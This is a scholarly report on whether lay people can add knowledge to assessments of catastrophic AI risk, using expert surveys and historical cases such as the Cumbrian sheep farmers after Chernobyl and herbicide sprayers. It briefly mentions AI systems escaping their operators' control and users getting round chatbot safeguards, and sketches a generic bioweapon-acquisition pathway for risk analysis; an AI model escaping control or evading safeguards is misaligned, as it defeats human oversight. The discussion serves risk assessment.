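# Lay knowledge and public deliberation in assessing catastrophic AI risk

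## What would it mean for non-experts to contribute knowledge about catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or human extinction. People could cause such harm by misusing an AI system, for example to design a weapon, or it could come from an accident or a system that escapes its operators' control. The companies that build the most capable models assess this risk, as do outside testing groups, government institutes and academic researchers. Nearly all the people who do this work are specialists, unlike the vast majority of those who would suffer the harm.

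People asked whether non-experts had anything to add about nuclear power, toxic waste and genetic engineering before they asked it about AI. One answer is that non-experts can only say how much risk they will accept, and in return for what. Another is that they also know things that specialists don't. If the public has only preferences, specialists can finish the assessment and then ask the public what to do about it, but if the public also has knowledge, an assessment made without it may be wrong.

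### Who assesses the risk now

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a broad picture of specialist opinion, drawn from 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job (at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation, a government AI agency, a think tank, or a university with a focus on AI risk) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one.

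The researchers used the Delphi method, a series of anonymous questionnaires in which experts see one another's answers and may change their own. In September 2025, each expert considered a risk, such as false information or loss of privacy, and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, read others' reasons, and revised their own answers if they wished. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

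"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisational-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel put the average probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, and at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The latter figure fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

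Saeri and colleagues present these numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Some panellists had nominated themselves, and people worried about AI risk may be more likely to do that. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens, and adding up the figures would not give it because the risks overlap.

The 21% also depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and a plague that kills a million people both count, so the 21% is not the probability of an AI-assisted plague. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments with stricter thresholds, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The difference in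 definitions probably explains much of that gap, but perhaps not all of it, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

Members of the public appear in the study as people the experts rated. The panel judged them highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, and at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. Those ratings may well be fair, but a hospital biosafety officer who had never worked on AI could not have joined the panel, even if she knew a lot about how dangerous samples go missing. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Daniel Fiorino objected to similar treatment of the public in research on environmental hazards. Agreeing with an earlier critic, he wrote that researchers treated people as a variable in the analysis and not as contributors to the decision.

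### Three reasons to involve the public

Fiorino, who was then a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, went on to give three reasons for public participation that writers on the subject still use. Kiss (2014), in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*, restates them:

- **Normative:** participation is right, because rule by technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals.
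- **Instrumental:** participation makes decisions more legitimate, so people accept them more readily.
- **Substantive:** participation improves the result, because lay judgements about risk are as sound as those of experts, or sounder, and because lay people notice problems and solutions that experts miss.

As an example of the instrumental reason, Webler and Tuler (1998) say in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making* that an agency that lets people take part may avoid an expensive lawsuit. They also point out that opponents of participation argue on the same three grounds. For instance, an opponent might say that lay people bring errors into a decision as well as facts.

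Only the substantive reason is about knowledge, so it is the one at issue here. The normative reason could hold even if the public knew nothing useful, and the instrumental reason could hold even if the public were mistaken.

One way to test whether non-experts have contributed knowledge about catastrophic AI risk is to check whether their input made the assessment more accurate. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) suggests checking whether more information went into the decision, but that test is too generous, since a workshop full of false rumours would pass it.

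The substantive reason also combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that lay judgement is as good as expert judgement, which researchers can show only by putting the same questions to both groups and comparing the answers. The second is that lay people sometimes catch what experts miss. A single confirmed correction is enough to show this, though not how often it happens. The second claim is much easier to believe about AI, since it could be true even if experts did better on almost every question.

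### The steps of an assessment, with one example

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone with no training in biology make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the management of such risks into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The first four steps establish how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable, and mitigation reduces it.

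The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has a similar sequence. Its safety chapter is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), companies that sign the code must always assess four risks, one of which includes biological weapons.

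When planning an assessment, the assessors decide which harms count, whom they will consult and how much risk would be too much. For example, they decide whether to consider a novice attacker acting alone or as part of a small group with money, and whether to count only deaths or also a hoax that empties a city. The US National Academies observed in 1996 that every effort to inform a decision about risk starts from some formulation of the problem, often an unstated one, and that people who see the problem differently will find the result inadequate. A non-expert can therefore object to how the problem is formulated before the analysis begins.

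**Identification.** Next the assessors list the sources of risk and write scenarios. In a typical one, a person decides to attack, obtains materials, produces the agent and releases it. A non-expert might add a pathway that nobody has listed. For example, a purchasing clerk at a university might know that orders on a professor's account arrive without anyone checking who placed them. If the assessors had assumed that a novice must deal with suppliers in person, the clerk would know a way around what they considered the main obstacle.

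There seems to be room for help in looking for previously unknown risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for such risks, because their policies concentrate on categories fixed in advance. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

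In the analysis stage, assessors gather facts, test the model and work out how the harm would unfold. The Code's list of ways to gather facts includes expert interviews and panels, as well as "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations". It gives the effect of models on people, including vulnerable groups, as an example of what the lay methods can be used to study. Lay people therefore contribute mainly as witnesses to what AI has done to them. This role is more useful for assessing a chatbot that harms its users than a weapon that nobody has yet made.

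Another accepted method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Researchers have run one with biology novices in a real laboratory. Novices in such a study provide data, but researchers do not ask them what they know. A laboratory technician might instead contribute by challenging an assumption. If the company infers from written exam questions that its model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, the technician may reply that beginners fail at the manual technique, which written instructions leave out. This correction would lower the estimate of the risk, so outsiders' contributions need not always raise it.

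The analysis ends in an estimate of probability and severity. For any one pathway, the probability of an attack is a product:

P(attack) = P(attempt) × P(materials, given an attempt) × P(production, given materials) × P(release, given production)

If the pathways don't overlap, the total probability is the sum of their individual probabilities. A fact contributed by a non-expert changes one factor in a pathway's probability. If the assessors had put the chance of obtaining materials at 1 in 10, and the clerk's evidence showed that it was 1 in 2, the probability of that pathway would be five times higher. A new pathway adds a term to the sum. An objection to an assumption may show that the assessors measured a factor badly. A non-expert could also estimate the total probability directly.

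**Evaluation.** Finally, the assessors compare the estimate with a limit. Under the Code, companies choose this limit themselves, as CSET notes, but must set it in advance. Few have made theirs precise. Every company that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Non-experts can contribute a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people would kill a hundred people a year on average. Someone might refuse that technology but accept one that kills a hundred people a year one at a time, without being wrong about any fact.

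### Which of these are knowledge?

A simple test is whether somebody could check the contribution and find it true or false. The clerk's claim passes because an auditor could place a harmless order and see whether it arrives. The technician's passes because researchers can watch beginners at work. Passing shows only that a claim is of the right kind, not that it is true. If the clerk is mistaken, the check only confirms what the assessors already believed.

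A missing pathway is harder to check as a whole, since nobody is going to carry out the attack, but investigators can often test its steps separately. An objection to the framing usually combines a factual claim with a judgement about what matters. For example, if someone objects that an assessment leaves out hoaxes, anyone can confirm the omission by reading the assessment, but whether it ought to include them is a matter of judgement.

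A single outcome is weak evidence about whose probability estimate was better. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance within five years, another gives it 1%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first person had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A better check is a person's record over many questions, and this applies to experts as much as to anyone else. The Delphi panel's single estimate of 21% is no better supported than a layperson's guess would be, unless there is some independent reason to trust the people who gave it. Their knowledge of the subject is one such reason, though not a decisive one.

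A judgement of acceptability fails the test, because no observation could show that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is too high. A survey can check whether most people in a country would refuse such a risk, but the result is knowledge about their preferences, not about the risk. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction among their panel's disagreements. They argue that better evidence could in principle settle who is vulnerable to a risk, whereas who should bear responsibility is largely a question of values. It is disputed whether facts and values can be separated this clearly in a real assessment, and the choice of a million deaths as the threshold for catastrophe already seems to involve both.

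### Three groups that people call "the public"

Writers on participation have long been uneasy about what to call non-experts. Webler and Tuler rejected "nonscientists" as belittling and chose "lay people", though they granted that a community's local knowledge is a kind of expertise. The problem for this report is that "the public" can mean at least three groups, who have different things to contribute.

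Citizens chosen by lot, so that the group resembles the population, are well placed to report a society's values, and they may ask a question that specialists have stopped asking. But being chosen by lot does not make them likely to know how laboratories buy their supplies.

People affected by a system have usually experienced what it does. The Delphi study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines "affected stakeholders" as those whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly, and lists users separately. An engineered pandemic, for example, would affect everybody, but no one has lived through one that AI helped to cause. Families living beside a leaking waste dump can describe the smell and the illnesses. The future victims of an AI catastrophe have just as strong a claim to be heard, but much less experience to report.

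Practitioners in other fields, such as clerks, technicians and biosafety officers, are not experts in AI, but they are skilled in work that forms one step in the sequence of events leading to harm. If non-experts know facts that bear on catastrophic AI risk, these practitioners are the most likely to know them.

Organised campaigns often represent all of these people. Fiorino complained that citizens had come to participate in American environmental policy mostly by joining or supporting interest groups that acted on their behalf. Such groups may employ their own scientists, in which case a good point from them is little evidence of what lay people know.

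Evidence about one group of non-experts may not apply to another. The sheep farmers of Cumbria are the best-known example of laypeople who knew something that government scientists did not. They were both practitioners and affected people and, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, were not chosen by lot. Their case may therefore be quite relevant to biosafety officers but much less so to a citizens' assembly.

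## What did the Cumbrian sheep farmers know, and was it lay knowledge?

The Chernobyl nuclear reactor in the Soviet Union exploded on 26 April 1986. In the first week of May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the passing cloud and onto British hills. The government assured people that there was no risk to health. But on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open hill land of north-west England. The ministry's limit was 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks, and in July it extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012 (Nisbet, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, 2026).

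Brian Wynne told the farmers' side in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He directed a centre for science studies at Lancaster University, and his team had done more than fifty interviews with farmers, their wives, officials and scientists. The paper became a standard example in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, trust and use scientific knowledge. Nisbet, a radiation protection specialist, relies largely on Wynne for how officials treated the farmers, so the two accounts are not independent on that point.

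Wynne and Nisbet also count the affected farms differently. Wynne writes of more than four thousand restricted farms in Britain, and of about five hundred in the first restricted area of Cumbria, which the ministry cut to 150 within three months. Nisbet counts the whole United Kingdom at the start of the restrictions in June 1986, and the figures in her table add up to 9,792 farms, including 5,100 in Wales and 1,670 in England. Northern Ireland, which Wynne leaves out, had only 122 of them. Wynne's national total seems to be for the period after July, when the restricted area had shrunk, which may account for much of the difference. It doesn't explain why Wynne gives about five hundred farms for the first English restrictions and Nisbet gives 1,670.

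### Why the scientists expected three weeks

Lambs excrete caesium quickly. By Nisbet's account, the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days, so after *t* days a lamb that began with a concentration C₀ has

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/12)

After three weeks about 30% remains. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would fall to about 450, and any lamb that started below about 3,400 would end up under the limit.

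The formula only works if the lamb eats no more caesium. The scientists thought this was nearly true, because they expected rain to wash the caesium off the grass and into the soil, where it would stay. That is what happens in lowland clay, which binds caesium so tightly that plants can't take it up. But the soil of the fells is acid peat, in which caesium stays chemically mobile. Roots took it up, the lambs ate it with the new grass, and the cycle repeated. When a lamb keeps eating caesium at a steady rate, the concentration in its body settles at the level where it excretes as much as it eats, rather than falling towards zero.

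Wynne says scientists had studied physical properties of peat soils, such as erosion, but not whether caesium stays mobile in them. They took about two years to find the mistake. Their belief that lambs would lose their contamination seems to have been right. When lowland farmers bought contaminated lambs and put them on their own land, the contamination fell and the farmers sold them at a profit.

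Meanwhile the scientists kept telling hill farmers not to sell their lambs yet, saying the levels would soon drop. Farmers who took this advice ended up with more animals than they could feed, and some lost their compensation because they had not sold within the official period.

### What the farmers got right and wrong

The farmers were most clearly right about grass. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until the caesium had gone. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and farmers sell their lambs in late summer and autumn partly because it runs out. One farmer told Wynne's team that the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another explained that selling twenty lambs leaves more food for the next twenty, which then fatten faster, while keeping them all damages next year's lambs as well. Overgrazing soon followed. According to Nisbet, the government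 responded to it on 18 August with a scheme called Mark and Release, which let farmers sell lambs above the limit if officials first marked them with paint. Nobody could slaughter a marked lamb until it had passed a later test.

They also foresaw a problem with an experiment. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the grass, scientists spread different amounts on different plots of fellside, fenced sheep into each plot, and tested the animals at intervals. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the trial. The scientists went ahead, the sheep lost weight, and, according to Wynne, the researchers quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

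Wynne notes in an endnote that the scientists who published the trial's results also reported the weight loss, but suggested that the bentonite might have caused it. The sheep on untreated plots could help settle this, because if they lost as much weight as the others, bentonite was not the cause. Wynne doesn't give their weights. The farmers correctly predicted what would happen and were probably right about why, but the paper doesn't prove their explanation.

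Farmers also noticed things by watching scientists at work. One described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test. The official measured the failures again and got the number down to three. The farmer pointed out that the tester had to hold the counter against the animal's backside, and that sheep jump about. He had spotted a real source of error. Testers who repeat only the failures can correct mistaken fails but will not find mistaken passes. This does not seem to have let bad meat through. Nisbet reports that officials tested more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none above the limit.

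When the ministry said that the fells had not been significantly contaminated before Chernobyl, the farmers also sensibly asked to see the earlier measurements. They first received a document containing only data from after the accident, and then older data from the coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had measured the nearby uplands, so the ministry had no way of knowing whether its claim was true.

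The farmers asked because many of them suspected Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast formerly called Windscale. In 1957 a reactor there had caught fire and spread caesium over much the same hills. On the ministry's map, the area that stayed under restriction was a crescent close to the plant. Many farmers concluded, mostly in private, that at least some of the caesium had come from Sellafield, and some thought that none of it had come from Chernobyl.

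Scientists replied by pointing to the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which they called a fingerprint. This ratio rises as the material ages, because half of any caesium-137 decays in about thirty years and half of any caesium-134 in about two. It was about 2 to 1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about 10 to 1 in typical Sellafield material, which was several years old. For at least a year, official scientists said publicly that the fingerprint ruled out Sellafield as the source. Wynne reports that officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest had come from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

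A ratio is harder to interpret when a sample contains caesium from more than one source. Suppose that half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the other half was so old that its caesium-134 had almost all decayed. The ratio would then be about 5 to 1, which matches neither source. A scientist could still use it to estimate how much each source contributed, but would first have to consider that the sample might be a mixture.

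So the farmers were partly right. Some of the caesium did not come from Chernobyl, but the farmers who thought none of it did were wrong. It is unclear how much came from Sellafield, because the official admission grouped the 1957 fire with weapons tests, which had scattered caesium over the whole country. Some of the farmers' reasons were also weak. One farmer argued that the radioactive hot spots lay just where steam from Sellafield's cooling towers met the hills. Scientists recognised that low cloud and mist can deposit radioactive material, but that doesn't mean the steam was the source. Closeness to Sellafield also can't explain why, on Nisbet's figures, the first restrictions covered three times as many farms in Wales as in England.

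Wynne does not report any farmer predicting that the contamination would last for years, although in the popular version of this story the farmers knew this and the scientists wouldn't listen. A Welsh farmer told the BBC in 2011, in an interview that Nisbet quotes, that farmers "were told, and presumed" that it would be over in weeks or months. The people who said they had expected it to last were ecologists. Some of them told Wynne's team that they had known at the time and had warned the government, but that its advisory bodies were dominated by people who thought like physicists. They said this afterwards, so it's weaker evidence than a dated memo would be. If it is true, the government could have avoided its largest error by listening to different scientists, without consulting farmers.

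It would have been surprising if the farmers had known where the caesium came from. Nobody can see or smell it, and nobody had measured it on the fell tops, so a lifetime of farming there would have taught them nothing about it. They were less reliable about its source than about things they had seen many times, such as how quickly a flock grazes a field bare or what happens to a hill sheep when it is fenced in.

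### How dangerous was the lamb?

The farmers' best claims were about how to manage the sheep, and would not have changed anybody's estimate of how much harm the meat could do. So those claims don't show that the farmers were right about the risk and the government was wrong.

In the summers of 2010 and 2011 the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over the restrictions, surveyed sheep as they came off the hills, when their caesium levels are highest. Its consultants used the results to estimate the radiation dose to people who ate unusually large amounts of the lamb. Nisbet reports doses from less than 0.05 to 0.21 millisieverts a year, with an average below 0.09. The usual benchmark for long-term exposure is 1 millisievert. The risk to consumers was therefore very low, and the agency lifted the restrictions.

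This is weaker evidence about 1986, because by 2010 over 40% of the caesium-137 from Chernobyl and nearly all of the caesium-134 had decayed. But it suggests that the restrictions, at least in their last years, burdened farmers heavily and protected consumers very little. Officials had chosen the limit of 1,000 becquerels for an emergency, and Nisbet says they kept it for years without question. Farmers and the meat trade kept asking when the restrictions would end. The idea of judging the restrictions by the dose people received, rather than by the concentration in the meat, came from an expert body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

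Official planning for accidents may also have had a gap, and pointing out such a gap is closer to the kind of contribution that a risk assessment needs. A month before Chernobyl, the government's radiation advisers had published reference levels for use in an emergency. Cumbrians Opposed to a Radioactive Environment, a local campaign group, told Parliament in 1988 that these had overlooked sheep meat altogether. A hill farmer might well have noticed the omission beforehand, but nobody seems to have asked one.

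In 1997 government radiation advisers, including Nisbet, did consult farmers and others about alternatives to testing every sheep. One was to give the animals Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the amount of caesium their guts absorb. Farmers or other participants rejected many of the ideas because they would harm protected land, damage the reputation of hill lamb as a natural product, cost too much or fail on a large scale. The consultation didn't end the testing, but if somebody had asked the same questions in June 1986, the government might never have told farmers to keep their lambs in the valleys.

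### What Wynne thought the case showed

Wynne was more interested in why the farmers disbelieved the scientists they met than in whether the farmers made good scientists. He argued that people judge information about a risk partly by judging the institution that supplies it, and that they are right to. He said the farmers had in effect been asking whether the scientists' predictions had come true, whether the scientists took account of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, whom they worked for, and whether those employers had been open in the past.

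When interviewers asked farmers why they rejected the fingerprint evidence, many began talking about the fire of 1957. The interviewers later realised that this answered their question, though at first they had thought it did not. The authorities had kept much about the fire secret for decades, and the farmers saw no reason to believe them now.

If an official has misled you before, you have a good reason to give the official's assurances less weight, but you can't work out from that where the caesium came from. Some farmers went from distrusting officials to definitely believing that Sellafield was to blame, which needed evidence of its own.

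But their distrust was selective. Farmers thought well of the local Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose scientists admitted uncertainty and listened to them. The institute made the first national maps of the contamination, which *The Guardian* published in July 1986 after pressure on the laboratory's director to withhold them. The farmers knew little about radioecology, but in this case they seem to have identified the more forthcoming scientists. Nisbet also credits local officials, auctioneers and farmers' union staff with rebuilding some trust over the years, but the farmers' mistrust of central government lasted.

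The farmers often kept their doubts to themselves. Many had relatives, neighbours or casual workers employed at Sellafield, and they refused to voice their suspicions to journalists. Wynne thought an attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows". People whose livelihoods depend on a company may not volunteer bad news about it on a form, which matters for anyone trying to collect what non-experts know.

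### Collins and Evans: experts without certificates

Ten years later, the Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) agreed in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the scientists should have listened to the farmers, but denied that the farmers were laypeople. A layperson is by definition not an expert, so "lay expertise" is a contradiction. The farmers had esoteric skills that took years to learn, but no certificates for them. Collins and Evans called such people experience-based experts, and stressed that they are found in small specialist groups rather than throughout the population. On this reading, two groups of specialists failed to cooperate in Cumbria, and the case does not support asking the general public about technical matters.

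Collins and Evans were worried about where their own field was heading. By their account, social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s largely took the authority of science for granted. From the 1970s, researchers in STS showed how much scientists rely on ordinary social judgement to settle their disputes, and argued for letting more people into technical decisions. Collins and Evans accepted all this but thought that, once official scientists had no monopoly on expertise, there was no principled limit on who counts as having it. They called this the Problem of Extension and proposed sorting people by what they can do.

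They began with their own work as sociologists. A sociologist who starts studying physicists has no expertise in physics, but after long enough in their company may gain **interactional expertise**, which is enough command of the subject to discuss it competently with specialists without being able to do research in it. **Contributory expertise** is enough skill to add to the work of the field. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep and how the sheep live on the fells, but no interactional expertise in radiation science, so they struggled to make their points in a way the scientists would take seriously.

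For two groups to combine their knowledge, only one of them needs interactional expertise in the other's field. The ministry's scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to understand the farmers' objections, or the farmers could have used an interpreter who understood both farming and the science. Collins and Evans suggest a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. AIDS activists in San Francisco solved the same problem by learning the scientists' language themselves.

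Collins and Evans separate expertise from the right to be consulted by imagining that London financiers buy the farms just before the accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers now have a strong claim to a say in what happens to the sheep because they own them, but they know nothing about sheep. The scientists still need the farmers' advice as much as before, even though the farmers no longer own the flocks. Owners can vote or send a solicitor to represent their interests, but a skill can only be exercised by someone who has it.

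Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no more authority than other citizens on technical questions outside their own specialism. In their view, the people qualified to judge a scientific dispute are the few, often about a dozen, who have done relevant experiments or worked on relevant theory, together with any experience-based experts whose skills bear on it. Collins and Evans also describe cases in which they think the public had too much influence, such as staged crash tests that television viewers lacked the knowledge to interpret.

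This account seems right to me about grass and fences, but only if one also accepts its limits. Those limits are easier to see in Wynne's evidence than in the theory.

Collins and Evans credit the farmers, who lived near a nuclear plant, with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. But hardly anyone had monitored radiation on the fells before Chernobyl, so the farmers' expertise was in sheep and can't have included much knowledge of radiation.

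Anyone who had lived near Sellafield since the 1950s, such as a postman, could have had the same reasons as the farmers to be suspicious of it, without any skill in farming. Such suspicion draws on what Collins and Evans call discrimination, the ability to judge a claim by who makes it, whether it is consistent and whom it serves, without understanding the science. Nearly everyone can do this to some extent, and people with a long history of dealing with an institution can do it better. So even on their theory, people with no specialist skill can contribute a judgement about the source of a claim, though not a new fact about the hazard.

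Their limit on participation also depends on the technology. With cars and personal computers, they say, users are so numerous and so involved in making the product work that nearly the whole public has relevant experience. They admit they have little to say about which kinds of experience count as relevant, but they rule out astrology because it isn't continuous with the specialists' knowledge in the way that sheep farming is.

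### The exchange of 2003

The same journal published replies to the paper the next year. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, objected that public participation not only adds expertise but also lets people challenge how an issue is framed, without which experts may give a good answer to the wrong question. She made a related argument that year in *Technologies of Humility*, asking governments to examine how they frame a problem, who is vulnerable, how harms and benefits are distributed, and what they can learn from experience.

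Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and restated his argument in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He said he had never claimed that the public knows more than scientists, and he took it as obvious that scientists know more about the technical questions they have trained for. His complaint was about who decides which questions to ask. When officials call a dispute a "risk issue", they assume that risk is what people are worried about. They then conclude that anyone who still disagrees with the risk scientists has misunderstood the science, so they explain it again. But people who object to genetically modified crops, for example, may be asking who will own and control them, and estimating the health risk doesn't answer that question. Wynne argued that every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is, even those who can't calculate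 a risk.

After Collins and Evans responded in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), the remaining disagreement was about whether technical and political questions can be kept apart. As Wynne describes their position, they leave framing to democratic institutions and want only experts to settle the technical part. Evans defended the distinction again, with Alex Plows, in *Discriminating Citizens*. They accept that outsiders improve a technical debate by testing its assumptions, but say that making such arguments well usually takes some expertise. They give ordinary citizens a different role, on citizens' juries that hear competing experts and weigh what they say, including in decisions about which research to do.

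The Cumbrian case gives each side some support. The farmers' request for earlier measurements challenged the ministry's framing by changing the question from how much caesium Chernobyl had dropped to how much was already on the hills. It also exposed a factual gap, which a process that treated the request as politics and sent it to a different committee might have missed. But the farmers who asked had their businesses at stake and a nuclear plant nearby. The case doesn't show that a dozen people chosen by lot from the rest of England would have thought to ask.

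### What each side would predict for AI

Neither side was writing about catastrophic AI risk, so what follows extends their arguments to a case that they did not consider.

Collins and Evans would expect new facts to come from small groups with experience of one step in a possible catastrophe, like the purchasing clerk who knows that nobody checks who placed an order. They would expect a citizens' assembly to produce very few. They would also give AI researchers no special authority outside their specialism. A leading machine-learning scientist who has never worked in a laboratory would be no better qualified than a bus driver to say how hard it is to grow a virus, and much less qualified than a technician who had done similar work. The assessors would have to learn enough about that work to tell a good objection from a bad one, which the ministry's scientists failed to do with the bentonite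 trial.

Their point about cars and computers complicates this prediction. Chatbots are also products for the general public, so on their theory ordinary users would have relevant experience of how people come to rely on them or get round their safeguards. That experience could help in assessing misuse. It would help much less in judging whether a future system could escape its operators' control, since no user has experience of that.

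Wynne and Jasanoff would expect people to dispute the question. If asked how likely an AI catastrophe is in the next five years, members of the public might want to know who decided to build the systems, who profits, and why the companies that make them also assess them. An assessor who treated these responses as ignorance of the science would repeat the mistake Wynne describes. Trust would depend heavily on the record of the companies and governments involved, and a confident assurance that proved false would make later ones less credible, as it did in Cumbria.

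The two predictions are mostly compatible, and assessors could check them by recording what each group contributes. If nearly every factual correction came from people with relevant work experience, that would support Collins and Evans. If randomly chosen citizens' objections to the framing regularly led assessors to missing data or neglected scenarios, Collins and Evans would have drawn the boundary too narrowly.

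Such a record would take longer to build than it did in Cumbria. The farmers had handled sheep every year of their working lives, and their claims about valley grass were tested within weeks, but nobody can test a whole pathway to catastrophe like that.

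## In which other cases did lay people correct experts, and in which were they wrong?

The Cumbrian sheep farmers were right about grass and fences but much less reliable about where the caesium had come from. Other lay groups that challenged experts also often made some claims that were right and others that were wrong, or at least unproven, so it helps to ask how the people who made each claim could have known.

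### Instructions that people did not follow

British farm and forestry workers used the herbicide 2,4,5-T to kill nettles, gorse and scrub. It contained traces of TCDD, an extremely poisonous dioxin left over from manufacture. In July 1978 a minister told Parliament that the government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides had again found that products containing 2,4,5-T "can safely be used in the recommended way for the recommended purposes" (Hansard, 1978).

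The sociologist Alan Irwin described the workers' reply in *Citizen Science* (1995). Drawing on their experience of spraying, they said that on many farms it could not be done in the recommended way. Protective clothing was missing or too hot to work in, labels had become unreadable, and workers were in no position to refuse when an employer wanted a field sprayed on a windy day.

Suppose a share *f* of all spraying follows the instructions. Then

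average risk = f × r₁ + (1 − f) × r₂

where r₁ is the risk when people follow the instructions and r₂ is the risk when they don't. The committee's assurance was about r₁. The workers had no quarrel with that number when they said that *f* was well below 1.

In March 1980 the farm workers' union sent the government a dossier of cases in which members and their families had fallen ill. The next day a junior minister, Jerry Wiggin, told Parliament that there was no proper scientific evidence for refusing to handle the chemical, 2,4,5-T. When an MP suggested putting trade unionists on the committee, Wiggin said he could not conceive that they would be better qualified than its scientists (Hansard 1980). The trade unionists were not better qualified in toxicology, but they had information that the government was short of. A year later, another minister called the number of people who handled 2,4,5-T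 "uncertain" (Hansard 1981).

European scientists who also reviewed the dossier again assumed "good agricultural practice", but in the Commission of the European Communities' *Reports of the Scientific Committee for Pesticides* (1981) they cited evidence that partly answered the workers. Dow Chemical had examined 204 employees who made 2,4,5-T and were exposed to far more of it than anyone in normal farming. It found no clinical effects apart from occasional skin or eye irritation, which suggests that a farmworker without gloves might not be harmed either.

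That argument is reasonable for common illnesses, but 204 people are too few to reveal a cancer as rare as soft-tissue sarcoma, the one at issue. *Association between occupational exposures and sarcoma incidence and mortality* (Edwards, Voronina and colleagues, 2021) lists a British study of 8,036 men who had made or sprayed herbicides of this type, in which researchers had 15 sarcomas to analyse by 2012. At that rate, 204 men would be expected to have about 0.4 cases, and nobody could have noticed if the herbicide had doubled that number.

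The European committee could take account of how people actually behave when it had that information. It set an acceptable daily intake of 0.003 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and noted that wild berries could carry residues of 100 milligrams per kilogram three days after spraying. A 60-kilogram adult would reach the daily limit by eating less than two grams of these berries. The committee therefore advised against spraying hedgerows open to the public while fruit was ripening. It had no comparable information about what sprayers wore.

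The workers did not convince the committee that the herbicides had made them ill. It thought their evidence too flimsy, although it also said that Britain could halve its limit for dioxin in the sprays, as The Press reported in *Scientists urge care with 2,4,5-T* (1982). Swedish researchers had stronger evidence. A few sarcoma patients had worked with such chemicals, so Hardell and Sandström (1979), in *Case-control study*, compared patients with matched controls and found about six times the risk among people exposed to them. Later studies in New Zealand, Kansas and Canada found no increase. Edwards and colleagues pooled 16 studies of these herbicides and related chemicals and found an odds ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.82). The herbicides may well raise the risk of this very rare cancer, but farmworkers could not have detected that from their own experience.

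The claim about working conditions is more believable, although Irwin's evidence for it is mostly the workers' own testimony. A later case gives it some support. According to Hazards, a union-backed magazine, Britain's safety regulator surveyed sheep farmers who used a different group of pesticides and found that protective clothing and instructions were inadequate, but did not publish the report.

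AIDS researchers in the United States similarly assumed that patients would follow the rules of a drug trial. In the standard design, half the patients take the drug and half take a placebo, nobody knows who has which, and everyone avoids other treatments. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how activists, many of whom had the disease, told researchers that dying people would not follow these rules. Some patients had their pills analysed to find out whether they contained the drug. Others shared pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug, took forbidden medicines in secret, or lied about their history to get into a trial.

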